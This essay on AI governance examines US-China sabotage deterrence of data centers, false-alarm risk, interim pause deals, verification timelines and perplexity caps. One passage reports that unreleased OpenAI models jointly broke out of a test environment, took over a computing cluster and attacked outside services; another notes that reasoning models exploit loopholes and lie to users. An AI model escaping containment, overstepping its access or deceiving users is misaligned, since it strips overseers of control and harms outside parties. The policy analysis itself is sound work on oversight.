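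AWS divides each region into zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, but the strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payments were among the services affected. Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of those zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

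This is good evidence that large data centers are easy to damage and slow to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues had written about hypersonic missiles, but drones were enough to cause this damage. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), an attacker can shut down a large cluster by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. A setback of six months or more would also pass the test above, because it is longer than a four-month wait between attacks.

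The strikes are a much weaker precedent for a standoff. Iran was already at war, so it didn't have to decide whether an AI project justified starting one. Its state media said it had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations, not to stop anyone from training a model. The sites were also in small Gulf states, whereas a Chinese strike on a site in Tennessee would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

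Three damaged sites are also a small part of the industry. Haranas reports that Amazon committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. But an attacker may not need to hit that many. If a fast takeoff takes hundreds of thousands of chips, a few very large sites will matter far more than the rest, and three the size of Google's in Omaha would hold about 600,000 H100-equivalents. A developer that lost them could still move its research to other sites and take chips away from its customers, so the attacker would need to keep finding and hitting new targets.

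The damage to banking and payments is also a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. But a cloud company may run both in the same place, and an attack on the project would then look to the public like an attack on the services.

### What wears a standoff down

After the strikes, the Emirates began to consider underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This response is understandable, but it is also the one that would most undermine MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary site takes 18 to 30 months, an underground one would take between four and a half and twelve and a half years, so a site begun in January 2027 would be ready in mid-2031 at the earliest. They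 recommend that rivals agree not to fortify their sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

Protection against hackers could improve much sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports deterrence in principle, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and something close to war, without the smaller steps that are supposed to make the standoff manageable.

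Some RAND researchers nevertheless want the United States to make its AI harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict without interrupting American progress. Mazarr would also hide, scatter and fortify sites, and have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify a preventive war.

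If Mazarr is right about that, protecting sites is safer than leaving them vulnerable, because it removes the temptation to attack and nobody is about to win everything. But if takeoff is fast, protection removes one of the few means of stopping it. Governments will have to choose whether to protect their sites before they know which kind of takeoff they face. They may also end up with the worst combination, in which one side protects its sites while the other still relies on the threat of sabotage.

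Smaller clusters weaken a standoff even if nobody fortifies anything, because agencies are likely to miss them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs steadily increase the number of actors with a private reason to acquire an AI capability. Two governments that can deter each other may be unable to deter a dozen smaller projects, and each would worry that the other was secretly backing one of them.

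Countries without strong AI projects pose a different danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Russia has no leading AI industry to lose in retaliation. The United States could also mistake a Russian cyberattack on an American project for a Chinese one, starting a conflict with China that both governments had tried to avoid.

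The risk from false alarms adds up over time. Suppose two serious alarms a year lead officials to consider an attack, and each has a 5% chance of ending in sabotage that destroys the standoff.

| Years the standoff has to last | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 36% |

The rates are invented, and the real ones might be much lower between governments that talk regularly, or they might be higher. In the earlier RAND commentary, which Mazarr quotes, he and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other almost to the point of paranoia. Either way, a yearly risk that seems tolerable adds up to a serious one over ten years.

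### How long it could hold

An unverified standoff is most plausible between two governments that both believe in the danger, if takeoff takes at least six months and each could react much faster than that. The dangerous projects would have to depend on very large, unfortified sites. The two governments would also need a way to talk during an alarm, and the incident channel they agreed to create in September 2026 could help if it works.

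Even then, the standoff would probably last only one to three years. Koopmanschap and Barten thought nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a dangerous system takes between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, better algorithms will bring it within reach of a hidden site that size in seven months to a little over three years. The standoff could last longer if a hidden project were too small to go on to superintelligence quickly, as Davidson's argument suggests, but a faster takeoff could end it in weeks.

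A standoff is needed most when AI that can do AI research arrives, and it would have to continue until verification was ready. Short timelines make that period longer, because they start it sooner without bringing its end any closer. A standoff that has to last ten years is less safe than one that has to last only two. The table uses the start of 2029 and the start of 2032 as assumed dates for verification to be ready, which is roughly the range for the harder technical measures if serious work begins in 2027.

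| AI can do all AI research from the start of | Wait if verification is ready in 2029 | Wait if it is ready in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 years | 5 years |
| 2028 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 2032 | None | None |

An early standoff has the advantage that sites are still large and unfortified, which makes the threat of sabotage more believable at first. Such a standoff could plausibly last through a wait of one or two years for verification, but probably not four or five. If governments start work on verification only after a standoff frightens them into it, as Hendrycks and Khoja half expect, they will face the full wait no matter when AI arrives. Harack and colleagues estimate that verification could take five years of serious effort. Over that period, the standoff in the false-alarm example would have a 40% chance of breaking down.

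## A quick interim deal and what it would have to contain

The longer a standoff lasts before verification is ready, the more likely it is to fail. Governments might avoid much of that wait by signing a crude agreement early in a crisis and building the means to verify a better one while it holds. This idea draws on both sides of the debate, since a few actors with conspicuous data centers could reach a rough deal within weeks, but verification takes longer.

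A contributor to LessWrong turned the idea into a plan in 2026. It begins with a president who has come to fear that superintelligence could permanently escape human control and calls an emergency meeting at the White House. The president asks the heads of the AI companies whether they can slow down. Some have no good plan for doing so and expect competitors to undercut them if they try.

### From a crisis to a lasting deal

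The plan starts with a two-to-four-week scramble. Officials have to estimate how far ahead of China the United States is, whether China could be hiding large data centers, and what each country would do without a deal. The leading American companies sign a charter that sets out what they will not do and how they and the government will check on each other. Meanwhile, negotiators approach Beijing.

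The scramble ends in an interim deal meant to gain about three months. It sets strict requirements for data centers above a certain size, to delay the training of any AI that could do its own research unsupervised. The president can do most of this by executive action. The government also spends heavily on verification, as it did on Covid-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed. The contributor counts fewer than 100 people working seriously on verification today and would not be surprised if that number grew 100-fold or even 1,000-fold.

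A durable deal follows the interim one. By then, other countries have joined, inspectors have proper tools, and Congress may be involved. If people still want superintelligence, they can then work out how to build it safely.

The charter would be voluntary, so companies might not keep to it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) replies that the heads of the same companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and have sped up ever since. Record-setting models came out within weeks of Amodei's essay. This history is a good reason not to rely on promises, but the charter would also let rivals see who is breaking it.

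Under this plan, companies would hold back only as they neared unconstrained automated research, because the contributor sees no political will for stopping sooner. One reader objected that pausing now is simpler and more robust than promising to pause later at exactly the right moment. Another was unsure which option had more support. The public might accept either. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, though the poll does not show what they would give up to slow it.

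It would help if the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in advance which warning signs should prompt a deal. When those signs appeared, the two governments could negotiate terms right away instead of arguing about whether there was an emergency. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work between governments that don't trust each other.

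### The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis

Treaties are slow to take effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. The contributor expects the decisive period for AI to look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when John F. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days to work with poor information while factions quarrelled within both the American and Soviet governments. People in that position use tools they already trust, so the plan relies at first on spies, satellites, inspectors and export records.

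The end of the Cuban missile crisis supports this advice. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet ships carried the missiles home uncovered on their decks and American aircraft photographed them, which required no new inventions. But American intelligence did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had dozens of nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. An agency watching China's largest data centers could easily miss smaller ones in the same way.

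The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is weaker after the deal is made, because a pause in AI research is easier to reverse. Once the missiles had left Cuba, the Soviet Union could not secretly and quickly put them back. A data center that stops research still has its chips, and its owner can restart them quickly. An AI deal therefore needs someone to keep monitoring every site it covers.

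It is also unclear what would set off the scramble. IFP reports that in July several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI later called for slower development, but the autumn summits produced only talks, not limits. A scramble would therefore require a worse incident or a president more willing to act.

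### Three designs

MIRI has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site.

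Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to perform 10²². The 16-chip rule would therefore make the ban hard to break outside a monitored site, but many of the smaller runs that need approval could still go unnoticed.

IFP's conditional pacing is the mildest of the three, since it restricts nothing until automated research crosses a danger threshold. Until then, IFP supports only preparations that target serious and irreversible harms, hardly slow the spread of existing AI, and are worthwhile even if the danger never arrives. They should also not handicap cautious companies or countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

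| | Interim deal | Scher and colleagues | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Large data centers that could train self-improving AI | Training above 10²⁴ operations, research towards superintelligence, unmonitored groups of chips | Specified kinds of automated research, once they cross a threshold |
| Who signs | American companies, then the United States and China | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Nobody at first; American policy steers companies, and a joint approach with China may follow |
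| How it is checked | Intelligence, export records, inspections, companies checking each other | Chip tracking, inspectors with constant physical access, intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Company disclosures and government expertise, later verification technology |
| How it ends | A durable deal replaces it after about three months | When superintelligence can be built safely, possibly after decades | No set end; research can go on as it becomes safer |

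These could be successive stages of one policy. IFP's preparations would come before the crisis, and something like MIRI's draft could be the durable deal, which is why Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to it. But the two organisations want different futures. IFP expects AI to improve faster than it does now even if it is paced, while MIRI wants to halt development before AI can automate its own research. Governments can sign an interim deal before they settle which future to pursue, but a government that dislikes the likely answer then has a reason to let the deal lapse.

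### What the companies would measure

Every design needs some measure of when AI has gone too far. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as asking laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up. The limits would change over time, which Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

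Downes's criticism is too harsh if someone independent decides whether the safeguards are good enough, but it is probably right if each company judges its own safeguards under pressure from competitors.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a way to compare developers and set shared safety standards. A language model first learns to predict text, one token (word fragment) at a time. If it gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

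loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss

Each company would promise not to go below a common perplexity limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over limiting the number of training operations. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a compute limit becomes ten times looser, while a perplexity limit stays equally strict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason, while doubting that it is exactly the right measure.

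Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. First, it misses much of what makes models capable, because it is measured before reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models that predicted text almost equally well were ten points apart on Anthropic's capability index, which would be about five months of progress on Epoch AI's version. Second, loss is easy to game. For example, a developer could save some of its best training text for a later stage so that the model looks weaker when measured. Third, a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That is worrying because reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, are especially prone to exploiting loopholes and lying to users, as Scher and colleagues note.

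Ivanov quantified the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity cap, and a three-month cap would delay progress by about six weeks. Companies would probably also put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict, which would shorten the delay.

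Perplexity would work better as a measure in the companies' charter than in the deal with China, because American companies could let a trusted tester run the same text through their unreleased models. China is unlikely to allow such testing within weeks, and intelligence agencies cannot determine a model's perplexity from photographs.

Publishing these figures also has a drawback. Pachocki admits that they show competitors where OpenAI stands, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this kind of knowledge makes a leader cut corners. But Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve twelve days later. It was a small step, but Anthropic had quickly reciprocated a disclosure that could hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

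### Whether three months is enough

Three months is too short to finish verification, since even network taps would take several months at best. Extra money would speed up only part of the work. If a measure needs *s* months of work that can't be sped up and *p* months of work that goes *k* times faster with more staff, it takes *s* + *p*/*k* months. Suppose a device needs six months of design, then six months of manufacturing, installation and testing that can't be shortened. Designing it ten times faster would cut the total to 6.6 months, but even a thousand times as many designers could not bring it below six.

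In three months, governments could still exchange lists of sites, place inspectors at the biggest ones and decide what the equipment has to prove. Amodo says its engineers need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most. One possible claim is that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Another is that the AI doing a company's research is the same model that passed its safety tests. Negotiators could choose between these in the first few weeks, and engineers would then know what to build.

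The deal would have to last well beyond its first term. If the parties had to renew it every three months and each renewal had an 85% chance of success, it would have a 61% chance of lasting a year and a 32% chance of lasting two. A fixed end date would also tempt both sides to cheat shortly before it. If breaches take three months to detect, a three-month deal has only one round, but by the earlier calculation even two parties need two rounds. A safer deal would have no end date and would require a departing party to give several months' notice, longer than it takes to detect a breach.

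The deal has to restrict the use of existing chips, because nobody can plan and build a large data center in three months. A reader of the plan suggested a simple version of the data-flow limits described earlier, in which inspectors visually check that no high-speed network cables run between the racks at large sites. That would hinder big training runs, but a company could still run thousands of automated researchers without those cables, because copies of a finished model can run on small groups of chips. To slow automated research as well, the parties would need to switch off part of their capacity, at a large cost in lost business.

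The contributor assumes that only a few data centers could train a self-improving AI. That is less certain now, because Radar Digital reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The assumption is more likely to hold for the step after training, when the AI needs huge numbers of chips to do research quickly.

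### What happens when the deal ends

If chip production and algorithm research continue as usual, each month of waiting increases what developers can do. The table uses Emberson's 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's chips and the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Length of the deal | Growth in chips | Gain from algorithms | Possible jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
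| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 4-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 6-fold | 20-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 36-fold | 390-fold |

A doubling after three months is unlikely to be a disaster by itself, but a 20-fold jump after a year of renewals is much riskier. Verification needs at least about a year, so the first version of the deal could ignore chip production, but any extension would have to deal with it. Scher and colleagues would slow the growth in both columns by sending new chips to monitored sites and restricting algorithm research. A milder clause could let companies use new chips to serve customers but require them to restart training in steps, perhaps doubling effective compute each time and testing the result before the next step. Inspectors would need to be able to check those steps by the time training restarts.

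### Whether the leader loses its lead

The contributor puts China about six months behind the American frontier, but thinks China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped, because it would have less to copy. At the middle of that range, a three-month pause by the United States alone would use up a quarter of the lead. It would use up half if the lead is six months, as Scher and colleagues assume, and all of it by Raschka's lowest recent figure. The United States could therefore start the interim deal alone but could not safely continue it that way.

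If both countries stop, the gap between them stays roughly the same, so Beijing may refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, accept the loss of the American lead and list it among the drawbacks of their draft.

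A short deal avoids this problem for a while. China can tolerate three months in second place, and three months without progress barely hurts an American company if its rivals have stopped too. But each renewal makes the ranking look more permanent, so China would probably ask for more each time. The United States could offer access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, one of the benefits Scher and colleagues would use to attract other states. This would be a smaller concession than giving up the lead, but it would be hard to reconcile with tighter chip controls.

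### How earlier interim deals ended

Three nuclear cases give some idea of what happens to stopgaps.

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without inspections, while they negotiated a ban. The pause was first offered for one year and lasted almost three. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The Soviet Union gained because it had prepared for the pause to end, while the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

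The 1972 Interim Agreement limited American and Soviet missile launchers and was due to last five years. When it expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated. The Senate never approved the treaty meant to replace it, but both sides broadly kept to the limits until 1986. The temporary agreement became nearly permanent, and so did its lack of a limit on warheads.

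Iran's 2013 interim nuclear deal is the closest match to the plan. It took effect in January 2014 and was meant to last six months. The parties extended it repeatedly and reached a full agreement in July 2015, which the United States left three years later. International inspectors were already working in Iran, using methods they had developed over decades.

All three deals outlasted their first deadline. This may be partly because people forget the ones that fell apart in weeks, but it suggests that collapse on day 90 is not the main risk. A crude AI deal could last a year or two while its gaps widened, then end when only one side was ready. The 1961 case is a strong argument for a notice period and for letting each side monitor the other for signs of preparation.

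### The case for waiting

Some people think the United States should not sign a deal until it has equipment that can prove compliance. A crude deal signed sooner would rely on foreign inspectors, who might steal a company's methods, and on intelligence, whose false alarms could destroy the deal and make the next one harder to sign. Limits written in two weeks may also be bad, and bad limits can last a long time, as one in the 1972 agreement did. With better tools, governments could restrict only the dangerous research.

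These are good arguments if AI that can do all AI research is five years away. Governments could then finish most of the equipment first, and an early, clumsy pause might use up the public's patience. But if such AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a government that insists on full assurance will in practice have no deal in place when it needs one. Scher and colleagues add that delay can make monitoring impossible, as chips spread and AI begins to improve itself quickly.

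Work on verification equipment can start whichever course governments choose, but people disagree about how much to do now. The contributor thinks most of the elaborate verification research can wait until an interim deal brings in money and staff. For now, the plan is to offer prizes for ready-to-use tools, survey what existing intelligence methods can do, and draft the memo the president will need. One reader could not think of more than a couple of weeks' worth of such preparation. Another defended longer-term research but would still prioritize prototypes that could be used soon over speculative cryptography.

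How much time an early start saves depends on when the crisis comes. For example, a device might need 12 months of design and then 12 months of manufacturing, installation and testing. If nobody starts until the crisis begins, and design then goes ten times faster, the device is ready about 13 months into the crisis. If engineers start now at the ordinary pace and the crisis comes in a year, the device is ready 12 months into the crisis, so starting early saves only about a month. If the crisis comes in two years, the device is ready when it begins, and starting early saves the full 13 months.
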